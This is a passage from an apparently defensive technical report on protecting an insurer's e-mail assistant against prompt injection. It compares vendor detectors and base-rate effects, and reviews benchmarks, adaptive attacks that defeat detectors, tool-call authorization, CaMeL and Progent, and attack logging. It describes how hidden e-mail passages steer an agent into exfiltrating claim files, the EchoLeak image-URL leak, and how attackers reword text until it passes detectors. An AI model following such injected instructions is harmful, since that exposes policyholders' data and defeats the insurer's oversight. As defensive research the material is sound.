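| What it scans | prompts and responses, except the model's reasoning | user prompts, documents and tool results | prompts and responses, each without the earlier conversation |
| Other filters in the same product | harmful content, banned topics and words, personal data, factual and logical checks | separate Foundry filters | harmful content, personal data, malicious links |
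| What the customer sets | strength for each category, banned topics and words, action | scan points, annotate or block | one of three confidence levels, record or block |
| Can an administrator stop callers from skipping it? | yes | not documented | partly |

Prompt Shields fits the insurer's problem best on paper, because it categorizes attacks by the user separately from attacks in documents. The insurer has to select tool responses as a scan point if its assistant fetches e-mails through a tool. AWS improved Bedrock's prompt-attack filter in 2025 by introducing a Standard tier that supports up to 60 languages (*Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics*, 2025). Customers who want this tier must let AWS process their text in more than one region. An insurer with rules about where policyholders' data may go should check the list of regions first.

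Model Armor can screen PDFs, but not when it runs inline with Google's Gemini models, according to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*. The insurer would have to send each PDF repair estimate to Model Armor in a separate call. AWS also offers a separate call, ApplyGuardrail, which works for models hosted elsewhere too (AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*). A separate call only returns a verdict, and the customer's code has to act on it.

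The callers who might skip screening are usually the customer's own developers. A developer in a hurry can leave out the request field that turns the detector on, while the e-mail's sender cannot change the request's settings.

AWS has the strongest solution to this. Since April 2026, a central security team has been able to impose a guardrail on every account in its organisation (*Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards*, 2026). If a developer adds another guardrail, Bedrock applies both, using the stricter setting where they differ.

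A developer could still undermine this by using input tags to select only a harmless part of the prompt for scanning. AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* (2026) tells administrators to set the policy to ignore tags, but the sample policy on the same page honours them, so an insurer that copied it would still let developers exclude text from scanning. AWS also documents a form of the policy with separate settings for system prompts and other messages, where "comprehensive" means that Bedrock scans everything regardless of tags. Administrators must create the guardrail in each region and should check which models the policy covers, since AWS lets them exclude some.

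Google's project-wide minimum, called a floor setting, is weaker. It applies to every covered Gemini call unless the request names a Model Armor template, which overrides it. Google Cloud's *Configure floor settings* describes a partial remedy, a check that new and modified templates meet the minimum. Floors set for a whole organisation or folder provide only this check, and Google Cloud enforces live inspection only for individual projects. Anyone with permission to edit the settings can also disable an inherited floor.

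Microsoft lets customers assign a guardrail to a model deployment, but also shows Prompt Shields settings in the body of a request. It doesn't say which takes precedence. The insurer can find out by sending a request that switches the shield off and checking whether the response still contains the shield's results.

PayPal's developers have no provider keys, so the gateway is their only route to a model. This also keeps them from opening accounts with other providers, which no setting inside Bedrock or Foundry can prevent.

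### Outages, streaming, encoded text and updates

When a detector fails, the service must either reject requests (fail closed) or let them through unscreened (fail open). PayPal's gateway fails closed for access control and data protection, and for spending limits once they are in force. It fails open for metrics, so losing a dashboard doesn't stop traffic. Google's inline integration fails open. If Model Armor is unreachable, returns an error or isn't available in the region, the Gemini platform skips screening and continues.

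Suppose a service receives a million requests, 100 of them attacks, and its detector is down for 0.1% of the requests. Failing closed rejects 1,000 requests, nearly all harmless. Failing open lets those 1,000 through, with about a one-in-ten chance of admitting any attack if attacks arrive at random. This favours failing open only if attackers can't exploit the failures, and text that reliably caused an error in the detector would get through every time. For an assistant that can send mail, a better choice is to keep drafting replies during an outage and hold them for a clerk. The insurer can do this only if the service reports that it skipped the screening.

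Streaming creates a similar conflict. Most chat applications show the answer while the model is still writing it, but a detector is most accurate when it has the full text. At 50 tokens per second, a 500-token answer takes ten seconds to generate. Screening the full answer before showing it delays the first word by at least that long, while screening it afterwards may mean withdrawing text the user has already read. PayPal's gateway by default releases each piece without waiting for an outside check, and handles the response text differently only where data protection requires it. In August 2025, Google Cloud limited inline Model Armor to non-streaming Gemini calls.

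The insurer can apply different rules to different outputs. Its code can't run a tool call before the call is complete, so screening a finished tool call or outgoing e-mail adds only the detector's delay. The insurer can stream text to the clerk, because reading it doesn't send it to anyone else.

Detectors also handle encoded text poorly. Model Armor doesn't decode base-64 and similar formats. *Protect your generative AI applications against encoding-based attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* gives AWS's reasons for not decoding everything. Attackers can nest one encoding in another, and product codes or programming examples can look encoded, so full decoding would be slow and cause false alarms. AWS instead lets encoded input through and screens the response. It also tries to block requests for encoded responses, and customers can ban encoded text altogether.

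This reasoning is sound for harmful content, such as dangerous advice, which has to appear in the response to do damage. It is weaker for prompt injection. If the model followed an encoded version of the hidden passage, it would output a request to look up an eight-digit claim number. An output filter would find no harmful content in that request, because it looks the same as the assistant's normal work.

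Finally, the detector can change. AWS periodically updates the models behind Guardrails, and the updates apply automatically even if a customer has frozen its configuration as a numbered version. These updates protect against new attacks without any work by the customer, but they can also suddenly change the false-alarm rate. Google's floor settings use a "Stable" filter version by default, which a template can override.

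AWS advises customers to keep testing. The insurer could store 1,000 ordinary e-mails and run them through the detector every week. This test would usually reveal a rise in the false-alarm rate from 1% to 2%, since the expected number of alerts would go from 10 to 20. The insurer should also keep a set of known attacks to test the detector.

### The base-rate problem

Even a good detector produces mostly false alerts when attacks are rare. Suppose the gateway handles a million requests, 100 of which are attacks. The detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests. It then raises 95 true alerts and 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999 false ones. The chance that a given alert is an attack is

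πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of requests that are attacks, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. Here it is 0.94%, or about one alert in 106. The table shows how this changes with the false-alarm rate. The last column assumes that a person needs two minutes to review an alert.

| False-alarm rate | True alerts | False alerts | Alerts that are attacks | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
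| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.94% | 336 hours |
| 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% | 36 hours |
| 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 49% | 6.5 hours |
| 0.001% | 95 | 10 | 90% | 3.5 hours |

Better detection hardly helps, because catching all 100 attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate would raise the share of true alerts only to 0.99%. For half the alerts to be true, the insurer needs a false-alarm rate of about one in 10,500.

Published detectors are far from that. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark of 18 models that screen for unsafe content, singles out PolyGuard-8B as good at judging prompts. It missed 9.58% of unsafe prompts and flagged 9.11% of safe ones. In the example, these rates would give about 90 true alerts and 91,000 false ones. Test prompts are probably harder to judge than a typical day's mail, so the real number of false alerts might be lower. *PromptArmor*, in its own tests of injection detection, had a false-alarm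 rate of 0.07% with GPT-4. That would still mean about 700 false alerts for 100 true ones.

False alarms also affect some senders more than others. NotInject is a set of harmless prompts that contain words typical of attacks. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), which promotes its own detector, reports that the Granite detector wrongly flagged 1.77% of the prompts with one such word and 10.62% of the prompts with three. A policyholder who writes "please ignore my previous e-mail" is therefore more likely than others to get no answer, and will probably get none if they try again.

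A second detector could recheck what the first one flags. If their errors were independent, two detectors with the rates above would leave 100 false alerts and 90 true ones. Both would probably misclassify the same phrases, though, so the improvement would be smaller. The insurer can do more by making each alert less disruptive. Blocking 9,999 harmless requests to stop 95 attacks would do most companies more harm than good, but holding a reply for a few minutes might be acceptable.

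### How detectors perform in independent tests

These calculations require accurate rates, which vendors seldom publish. AWS advertises that Guardrails block up to 88% of harmful content, but that figure covers much more than prompt attacks, and the announcement gives no false-alarm rate.

In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested 15 openly available detectors on the kind of text an assistant receives from its tools. Liu ran the correct tool calls for two sets of agent tasks, AgentDojo and τ-bench (customer service for a shop and an airline), without a language model. Every output was harmless because nobody had planted attacks. Liu then planted attacks, ran the same calls again and counted every output that had changed as an injection. This method avoids arguments over what counts as harmless. The comparison also included BIPIA, an older test with attacks in e-mails, tables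 and code.

The table shows seven of the detectors. The first two columns use each detector's normal threshold, and a task counts as stopped if the detector flags any of its outputs. The other columns give the share of attacks caught when the threshold allows 1% false alarms.

| Detector | False alarms, AgentDojo | Tasks stopped, AgentDojo | Caught, AgentDojo | Caught, τ-bench | Caught, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
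| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 28.9% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

A detector that scores well on one test may do badly on another. PIGuard leads on BIPIA but catches almost no attacks on AgentDojo, probably because its training data included 1,116 full BIPIA inputs. The form of those inputs seems to matter more than the attacks in them. PIGuard's training data also included most of the attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts, and it caught these attacks no more often than unfamiliar ones (52.1% against 55.8%). Horizon-Labs, which was trained on documents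 and tool results with planted instructions, did best on both agent tests, though its training data included none of their attacks.

False alarms are more predictable. Detectors that flagged many harmless outputs on AgentDojo mostly did so on τ-bench too. But a detector's false alarm rate on ordinary prose is a poor guide to its rate on tool outputs. ProtectAI v2 flagged 1.2% of business e-mails and 30.1% of AgentDojo's tool outputs. PIGuard classified a message confirming a password change as an attack with full confidence. An insurer that tested a detector only on its inbox could see few false alarms and then find that the detector stopped most tasks. It should test the detector on its own tool outputs, in the format the assistant receives.

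The input's format can greatly affect how often a detector raises false alarms. When Liu removed the field names from AgentDojo's outputs, PIGuard's false alarms fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, with almost no loss of detection at its normal threshold. Sheltron accepts a label for the source of a text, and correctly labelling tool results cut its false alarms on τ-bench from 85.6% to 4.4%. A gateway that already knows the source of each passage can supply that label without extra work.

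Liu also tried two general-purpose models as judges and told them what the user had asked for. At a 1% false alarm rate, they caught 54% to 78% of the attacks on the agent tests, less than the best small detectors. On BIPIA, one judge caught 61% to 69% of attacks involving code but only 1% of those that changed how the assistant did its actual task. An e-mail that asks the assistant to describe a weak claim as strong is an attack of the second type.

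These numbers are upper bounds, because all the attacks were fixed texts from public collections and Liu set the 1% threshold on the test data. Liu used an AI model to write the code and draft the paper, but has published the code, so others can check the results. Liu didn't test any of the commercial detectors in this comparison of services. Customers have to rely on their own tests for Bedrock and Prompt Shields in particular.

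*PromptArmor* measured 28.41% false alarms for a detector of the same DeBERTa family as ProtectAI v2, which is close to Liu's 30.1% and partly corroborates it. It also reports much lower error rates for its own method, such as 0.56% false alarms and 0.13% missed attacks with GPT-4.1, but those figures have no such independent support.

### Detectors against adaptive attacks

An attacker who wants a particular claim file can keep rewording the e-mail until it gets past the detector. Zhan, Fang and colleagues, who also developed the InjecAgent test, tested eight defences this way in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025). Three were detectors, and the others changed the prompt or retrained the model.

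The attacks succeeded more than half the time against all eight defences. One fine-tuned detector flagged 61% of the original attacks, but only 1% of the adapted attacks on one assistant and 10% of those on the other. The test favoured the attacker, who had full access to the inner workings of both the model and the defence. It had only 100 cases, and the assistants used models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

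Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* and defeated all of them. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of the defences were meant to stop jailbreaks, in which the end user tries to get forbidden material out of the model.

| Kind of defence | Defence | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the prompt | Spotlighting | over 95% |
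| | Repeating the user's request | over 95% |
| | RPO (jailbreaks) | 96% to 98% |
| Training | StruQ | every case tested |
| | Meta-SecAlign | 96% |
| | Circuit Breakers (jailbreaks) | 100% |
| Detectors | Protect AI | over 90% |
| | PromptGuard | over 90% |
| | Model Armor | over 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden test signals | Data Sentinel | over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

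The team used different tests for different defences, so the rates are not strictly comparable. Still, fixed attacks had succeeded far less often, in as few as 1% of cases against the prompt-based defences. Adding more detectors didn't solve the problem, because adaptive attacks got past several at once.

This study included only one of the three commercial products, Model Armor. Google has had a year to improve it since, and SecPO, the most robust of the trained defences described earlier, came later. But the reason the detectors failed probably still applies. Many of the successful texts looked like ordinary business instructions and showed no sign of trying to override anything. A detector that flagged them would also have to flag a lot of genuine mail, raising the false-alarm rate that the insurer is trying to keep down.

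In a competition with over 500 participants, human attackers collectively succeeded in every one of a selected set of scenarios, while the automated attack succeeded in 69% of them.

Nasr and colleagues partly agree with the usual argument that detectors still make attacks harder. They consider detectors useful against unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. The results for fixed attacks support this, since someone who copies a known attack has a good chance of failing against a detector like Horizon-Labs. Many attackers probably copy known attacks.

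There is much less evidence that detectors force a determined attacker to spend more money or time. Neither study measured this, and Nasr and colleagues expressly set the question aside. Their automated attacker saw the detector's score after every attempt, whereas the sender of the insurer's e-mail would see only a reply or silence. The insurer can preserve this advantage by never telling a sender that a detector flagged the message.

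Failed attempts can also reveal an attacker. If a detector flags 61% of unadapted attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker has about a 1% chance (0.39⁵) of making five without triggering an alert. Reviewers would then have to find those alerts among thousands of false ones.

An attacker can avoid both obstacles by practising elsewhere. Anyone can open an account with a managed service, switch on the same detector and refine an e-mail until it passes. The insurer would see just the finished version. Only the provider could notice an account sending thousands of slightly different versions of one text through a detector.

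## Checking tool calls and outgoing data outside the model

A detector has to recognise an attack however it is worded, but a permission check on tool calls examines only the action the assistant requests. If the e-mail about the dented door misleads the assistant, the assistant still has to specify a tool, a claim number and a recipient, and ordinary code can compare all three with the insurer's rules. However the sender rewords the e-mail, the theft still requires somebody else's file and an outside address.

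*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, places the check at the moment of the tool call. It applies complete mediation, an old security principle under which a system checks every access when it happens instead of trusting a credential it issued at the start. The model can choose an action but has no authority to approve one.

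Leaving the model to decide whether a tool call is allowed gives very uneven results. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) tested 15 models on eight attack scenarios based on recorded incidents with real agents. Among the fully evaluated models, the share of attacks refused ranged from 38% to 100%, and the most expensive model refused only half. With a separate authorisation gateway in place, no attack succeeded on any model, and the check took at most 0.03 milliseconds. Kodathala wrote both the scenarios and the gateway, so the gateway's success is unsurprising, but the variation between models is a good reason not to rely on refusals.

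### Permitted tools and permitted arguments

The simplest rule is a list of tools the assistant may use. It removes tools that a task never needs, but the insurer's assistant needs both the claims lookup and outgoing mail, which are the same two tools the thief needs. *ToolFence* (2026) makes the same point with a payment tool, since a model that is allowed to make payments can still fill in any recipient. The rules therefore also have to cover the arguments passed to each tool.

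| Tool | When the insurer's code permits the call | Effect on the hidden passage |
|---|---|---|
| Look up a claim | the claim belongs to the policyholder whose e-mail is open | the other policyholder's file stays closed |
| Send an e-mail | the recipient is the address in that policyholder's record | nothing goes to the outside address |
| Change an address or bank account | a clerk has confirmed this exact change | the clerk sees the new details first |
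| Fetch a web page | never | no data leaves in a web address |

Either of the first two rules would stop the theft, but the insurer needs both. If a clerk works through the whole inbox in one conversation, earlier policyholders' details stay in the context, and an attacker can ask for them in a later e-mail without the model having to look them up.

The code must take the policyholder's identity from the mail system and the insurer's records. If the model supplies the identity as an argument, an attacker who controls the model can pass the check by supplying a policyholder and claim number that match.

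Rules that check each call separately also miss harm that builds up over many calls. An assistant that answers 5,000 e-mails in a night may have good reason to open 5,000 claims, but a thief who has taken over many policyholders' mailboxes could use the assistant to copy a large part of the database. Surapani and colleagues list how to limit totals across calls among the main unsolved problems. A service can cap lookups per hour, but this is a crude substitute.

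### Credentials tied to the end user

Many assistants reach their tools through one powerful account that never expires. A request made for a clerk then reaches the claims database with the same credential as one prompted by a stranger's e-mail. A safer design gives the assistant a credential that works only for the current user and task and expires within minutes.

Kodathala's gateway ties each tool call to a person. The user signs every message with a secret key, and the assistant must attach the identifier of the latest verified message to each call. Like PayPal's gateway, Kodathala's keeps long-lived credentials off the assistant's machine.

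This stops an e-mail written as if it came from the head of claims. It is less effective against the hidden passage, which works through the clerk's own session. Kodathala acknowledges that such an injection is limited only by the user's permissions, and a claims clerk may well be allowed to open every claim in the company. The insurer should therefore apply David C's rule about reducing privileges and have the database restrict the credential further, to the claims of the policyholder whose e-mail the assistant is reading.

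### Confirmation by a person

The insurer may want a clerk to decide whether to allow a change of bank account. The approval has to cover the exact action, because otherwise the assistant could send a different reply from the one the clerk approved. *ZeroGate* (Wang, 2026) describes a signed pass that works once, expires soon and contains a fingerprint of the complete request. Just before the request goes out, a trusted program rebuilds it and compares the fingerprints. If the recipient or the text has changed since the approval, the pass fails.

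The confirmation screen should show the tool call's actual arguments, filled in by code, because a model misled by an attacker could describe a transfer to a stranger as "updating the customer's details".

Wang's experiments measured speed and consistency, so they don't show whether people notice a bad request. A clerk who sees 200 confirmations a day will probably stop reading them. The insurer should reserve confirmations for actions that are hard to undo and use argument rules for routine replies to addresses on file.

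### Where data may go

An assistant can leak data without sending an e-mail, by putting the data in a web address. When a program fetches a page or loads an image from that address, whoever runs the server receives the data. Limits on destinations must therefore cover every way a program can contact outside servers, including through the window that displays the assistant's answer.

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that became public in June 2025, used such a route. Copilot can search a company's mail and files on a user's behalf. Researchers at Aim Security showed that one incoming e-mail could make it put internal data into the address of an image in its answer. The user's browser then loaded the image without a click. Images could load only from a list of permitted hosts, but a Microsoft address on the list could forward requests to other servers. Microsoft fixed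 the flaw on its own servers.

A check on the finished answer would have prevented this loss by removing images and links to any host outside a short list, provided that no host on the list forwards requests. The insurer could go further and display replies as plain text, but users would lose clickable links. Restricting which tools Copilot may use would not have prevented the loss, because searching the user's files was its normal work.

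CVE-2026-21520, which became public in early 2026, affected Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents. The official description mentions only the exposure of sensitive information. According to Capsule Security, the company that reported the vulnerability, text entered in a form led an agent to read customer records and email them to an outside address. If that account is right, the data left through an ordinary tool call, and a rule on recipients like the one in the insurer's table would have blocked it.

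Rules on recipients also block some legitimate transactions. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, Kodathala's gateway blocked all seven harmful calls that the tested assistants made, but it also blocked one legitimate payment to a first-time recipient. Spotlighting, tested for comparison, blocked no payments by rule but let two injections succeed.

### Progent: a policy for each task

The insurer can write its table by hand because its assistant does only a few kinds of work, but a general office assistant gets a different task every time. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write the rules for each task and ordinary code to enforce them.

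Suppose a clerk asks the assistant to answer the e-mail about the dented door. The policy model receives the request and the list of tools, but no outside content. It writes a first policy *P*, which might allow reading that e-mail, looking up its sender's claims and replying to the sender. Code compares every tool call with the policy. Rules that forbid a call take precedence over rules that allow it, and a call that matches no rule fails. When a call fails, the assistant gets an error message with the reason, so it can carry on with the rest of the task.

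Some tasks need new permissions along the way. After a tool call, the policy model can propose a new policy *P′*, and this time it reads the tool's result, so the hidden passage may influence it. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of all calls that *P* allows. A program called an SMT solver, which determines whether logical conditions can hold together, searches for a call that *P′* allows and *P* does not. If none exists, then

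A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

and the narrower policy takes effect at once. Otherwise the change is an expansion and needs approval. If the e-mail tricks the policy model into permitting mail to an outside address, the solver finds that call and the change has to wait.

Shi and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o, now an old model, on AgentDojo.

| Setting | Attack success |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| First policy only, no updates | 2.5% |
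| Updates, with every expansion approved automatically | 1.0% |
| Updates, with a security-conscious person reviewing the policy and every expansion | 0% |

In the third row, the solver could not stop anything, because the system approved every expansion. The 1.0% rate therefore depends on the policy model, which attackers rarely fooled. Three kinds of adaptive attack aimed at the updates raised the rate only slightly. The approval step guarantees that permissions never grow unnoticed, and only 6% of updates needed approval. At that rate, if the insurer's assistant proposed 3,000 updates a day, the insurer's clerks would have 180 expansions to review.

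On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, attack success fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining successful attacks used tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of genuine tools. Hand-written rules brought the rate to zero. Shi and colleagues report that, on both benchmarks, the assistants completed about as many ordinary tasks as before.

The evaluation left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer the assistant towards a different but legitimate hotel, because Progent cannot stop an attack that stays within the permitted actions. Progent also doesn't check the assistant's text, so it wouldn't stop an e-mail that gets the assistant to describe a weak claim as strong. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that hand-written policies are error-prone, and that a hostile tool result can loosen the rules through an update.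 Human approval addresses the risk from updates only if the person reads the request carefully.

### CaMeL: a plan that outside content cannot change

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, fixes the order of actions before any model reads the e-mail. It builds on a design by Simon Willison that has a privileged and a quarantined model, like the assistants of Jacob and colleagues. For the dented door, it would work as follows:

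1. The privileged model receives the clerk's request and writes a short program in Python. The program reads the e-mail, extracts a claim number, looks up the claim, drafts an answer and sends it to the e-mail's sender.
2. An interpreter runs the program. Where the program needs something from the e-mail, the interpreter asks the quarantined model.
3. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it. Anything computed from the value inherits the label.
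4. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares these labels with the insurer's security policies.

When the quarantined model returns typed fields, the privileged model still reads their values. In CaMeL, the privileged model receives none of the returned values, so even instructions in free text cannot reach it.

The hidden passage cannot add a step to the program, but as with typed fields, it can still get the quarantined model to return another policyholder's claim number. Step 4 therefore has to keep the file for that claim from the thief. The file's label permits only its policyholder and the insurer's staff to read it, so the interpreter will not send it to anyone else.

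Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, measured how much each part contributes. They sorted the 144 combinations of task and attack in AgentDojo's banking tests. In 97, the attack needs an action that the user's task doesn't call for, so the fixed plan alone should stop it. In the other 47, the plan already contains what the attacker needs, such as a payment. With the policies off, 138 of 141 attacks of this second kind succeeded on one model, MiMo-v2.5. With the policies on, every attack failed, but the assistant completed only about half as many tasks. Garby and colleagues have a rival system to promote, so an independent repeat would be useful, though the direction of the effect is plausible. A policy based only on where a value came from will also block many harmless payments.

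In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on newer models, in systems where one agent delegates work to others. One of them also worked on the original CaMeL. They ran it without security policies, so the figures measure only the effect of the fixed plans. Each rate comes from 949 attacked tasks.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
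| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The few attacks that got past CaMeL all passed from one agent to another. For example, the insurer might have one agent that coordinates the work and another that sends mail. The coordinator cannot obey the hidden passage, but its program may paste a summary of the e-mail into its message to the mail agent. The mail agent treats that message as its user's request and bases its plan on it. Multi-CaMeL, the team's extension, sends instructions and data separately and rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

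Agents complete fewer tasks with this protection. On a separate benchmark of professional tasks, using CaMeL in each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. One difficulty is that the privileged model has to write code to handle a tool's result before the tool has run, so the insurer would have to document the exact format of everything its tools return, as the team did for its tests.

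Whether CaMeL is worth its drawbacks depends on the attacker. Nearly all of the benefit in the table comes from GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the fixed attacks almost never worked on the two strongest models even without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's score of zero may only reflect weak attacks in the benchmark. The better argument for CaMeL is that attackers cannot change a plan the privileged model has already written by rewording the e-mail, which matters against the adaptive attackers who defeated many detectors.

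The design still has gaps. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that the design trusts the initial request, so any policyholder's text that a clerk copies into it gets full authority. Garby and colleagues found two ways secrets can leak despite the labels. In one, the interpreter doesn't label a variable that a secret condition left unchanged. In the other, an attacker learns one bit each time a policy blocks an attempt and the system retries.

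### Agent platforms and how to bypass their checks

Providers have begun to sell permission checks with their agent platforms. AWS announced one for Bedrock AgentCore in December 2025. It runs at the gateway between an agent and its tools and blocks any call that no rule permits. The rules are written in Cedar, an access-control language, and can refer to the user and the call's arguments. Microsoft's Copilot Studio can send a planned tool call to an outside security service for a decision. By default, OpenAI's API requests approval from the customer's application before it calls a remote tool server.

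Each of these controls needs the right settings. AWS offers a mode that only logs decisions, for testing rules, but the insurer would be unprotected if it forgot to switch to enforcement. When Microsoft introduced its check in 2025, the agent went ahead if no decision arrived within one second, so a slow security service left actions unchecked. OpenAI lets customers turn approval off.

A check also covers only the calls that pass through it. Kodathala connected a gateway to two agent programs that still had their own built-in tools for files, web pages and system commands. The model used those tools for the sensitive action and never called the gateway. Progent has the same weakness when it runs as a separate proxy, because it then receives only calls to external tools. Calls to tools on the provider's own servers also bypass the insurer's code.

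The insurer should therefore disable every tool that duplicates a checked one, and make the claims database reject connections from anywhere but the gateway. It should keep the rules where the assistant has no permission to edit them. To test the controls, the insurer can submit a forbidden call for every tool by hand, without a model, and confirm that each one fails. It should repeat this test, which takes minutes, after every change to the assistant's tools.

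### A task the checks make impossible

Suppose the policyholder with the dented door writes again: "Please pay the garage directly. Their bank details are in the attached invoice." The clerk asks the assistant to take care of it. The account number appears only in the invoice, which is outside content, and the insurer has never paid the garage before. A rule that permits only known accounts would block the payment, but permitting any account named in an invoice would let anyone who can forge an invoice choose where the money goes.

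CaMeL's labels can't distinguish a genuine invoice from a forged one, because both have the same source. Attacks on Garby and colleagues' own system succeeded in only two of 1,296 runs, both involving a task in which the user asks the agent to pay as a file instructs. Their system can block these attacks too, but only by refusing to act on the file. They count four separately built systems with the same limit.

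A vaguer request from the clerk, such as "do whatever this e-mail asks", causes more trouble. CaMeL's privileged model has to plan without reading the e-mail. In Garby and colleagues' tests, a model given a similar task wrote a program with an instruction for each available tool and let the file's contents determine which ones ran. This gave the attacker control over the plan again, and two attacks succeeded with the policies off. Progent would start with permission to read the e-mail and then need approval for each further action.

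The insurer can still automate part of this work by defining a few requests that policyholders may make by e-mail, such as a status report sent to the address on file. The assistant then chooses among actions that are safe no matter who asks for them. Paying a new garage is not one of them, so a clerk has to call the garage on a number from an independent source, confirm the account and add it to the insurer's records before the assistant may pay it.

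## Logging attempted boundary violations

An attempted boundary violation is any input whose author tries to give it more authority than it has, whether or not the attempt works. When the insurer's code refuses to open another policyholder's claim file, the person who wrote the e-mail about the dented door can still try again with different wording, and the insurer will see a pattern only if it recorded the first attempt. Nearly every control on the request's path can produce evidence of an attempt.

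### Which events to record

| Event | Who can record it | Possible harmless cause |
|---|---|---|
| A role or tool marker inside a content field | the provider, when it encodes the text | a programmer quotes a marker in an e-mail |
| A detector alert, with or without a block | whoever runs the gateway | a policyholder takes back an earlier e-mail |
| A rejected format, such as an invented system message | the provider's interface or the customer's server | outdated client software |
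| A refused tool call | the code that runs the tool | a policyholder mistypes a claim number |
| A request that skipped screening | whoever runs the gateway | a detector outage |

These events can all have harmless causes, so the log should record each event separately from any judgement about it. For example, a nine-digit claim number might fail a format check when nobody has tried to cross a boundary, and a reviewer can note that later. The log should also include skipped screening, even though it isn't an attack in itself, because otherwise a morning when the detector was down looks like a morning without attacks.

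Logs should include blocked attempts as well as successful attacks. An attack usually succeeds because no control recognised it, so its records look like ordinary work. Blocked attempts are the part of an attacker's activity that the insurer can see, and their details can help it find attacks that succeeded. For example, if the insurer's code blocks an attempt to send a claim file to an outside address, the insurer can search its outgoing mail for that address to find out whether an earlier version of the attacker's e-mail worked.

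Microsoft's *Alerts for AI services* lists the alerts in Defender for Cloud, the company's product for monitoring cloud systems. One alert covers jailbreak attempts that Prompt Shields blocked, and another covers attempts it detected but did not block because of the filter settings or low confidence. Microsoft rates both as medium severity. The insurer should look at the unblocked attempts first, because the model received that text.

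### A complete record for the insurer's e-mail

Suppose the e-mail arrives at 9:14 and the document detector flags it. The insurer has set the detector to annotate, so the model still receives the text. A complete record of the alert might look like this (the values are invented):

| Field | Value | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Trace identifier | 7f3a-c219 | links every later model and tool call for this e-mail |
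| Time and record number | 09:14:07 UTC, no. 48,211 | gives the order of events and exposes missing records |
| Caller | API key no. 12 (never the key itself) | shows which key to revoke |
| Application | claims inbox assistant 4.2 | shows which team to contact |
| End user | clerk 0386 | shows whose session the assistant was using |
| Source of the text | incoming e-mail 55120, delivered as a tool result | shows where the attack came from |
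| Fingerprint | a short code computed from the text | finds the same text elsewhere |
| Encoding | 812 tokens, 0 of them reserved | shows whether the text contained real markers |
| Model | name and version | allows a repeat of the test |
| Detector and policy | document detector 3.1, policy 17 | explains the verdict |
| Verdict | attack, score 0.91 | allows a later change of threshold |
| Action | annotated and passed to the model | shows how far the text got |
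| Evidence | link to an encrypted copy of the e-mail | lets a reviewer read the text |

The log records the clerk and the e-mail in separate fields because the clerk didn't write the hidden passage. Microsoft recommends that applications pass the end user's ID and network address to Defender, partly so that the user can be blocked. Blocking the user makes sense after a direct injection, but after an indirect one it would lock out the clerk who opened the e-mail and wouldn't stop the sender.

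Two seconds after the alert, the model requests the other policyholder's file and the insurer's code refuses. The code writes a new record with the requested claim number, the rule that blocked the call and the same trace identifier. It writes another record to show that it held the draft reply for the clerk. Without the shared identifier, a reviewer would have to match the alert in one log to the refused lookup in another by time, among thousands of other entries. The insurer's code should create the identifier when it picks up the e-mail. If the model had to copy the identifier from call to call, the hidden passage could get the model to write a different one.

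The log includes an encoding field because a forged marker has the same logged text and fingerprint whether it reached the model as a reserved token or as ordinary text. Only the token IDs, or at least the number of reserved tokens in each field, can distinguish the two cases. A total token count for the whole request is much less useful, since a difference of five tokens is hard to notice in a prompt of several thousand.

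Logging the detector's version matters because providers update detectors without asking customers. If the insurer reruns the e-mail in March and gets a different verdict, it needs to know whether the detector or its own policy has changed. If a provider doesn't publish version numbers, the date of the verdict and the results of a weekly test set are a rough substitute.

### What the services record

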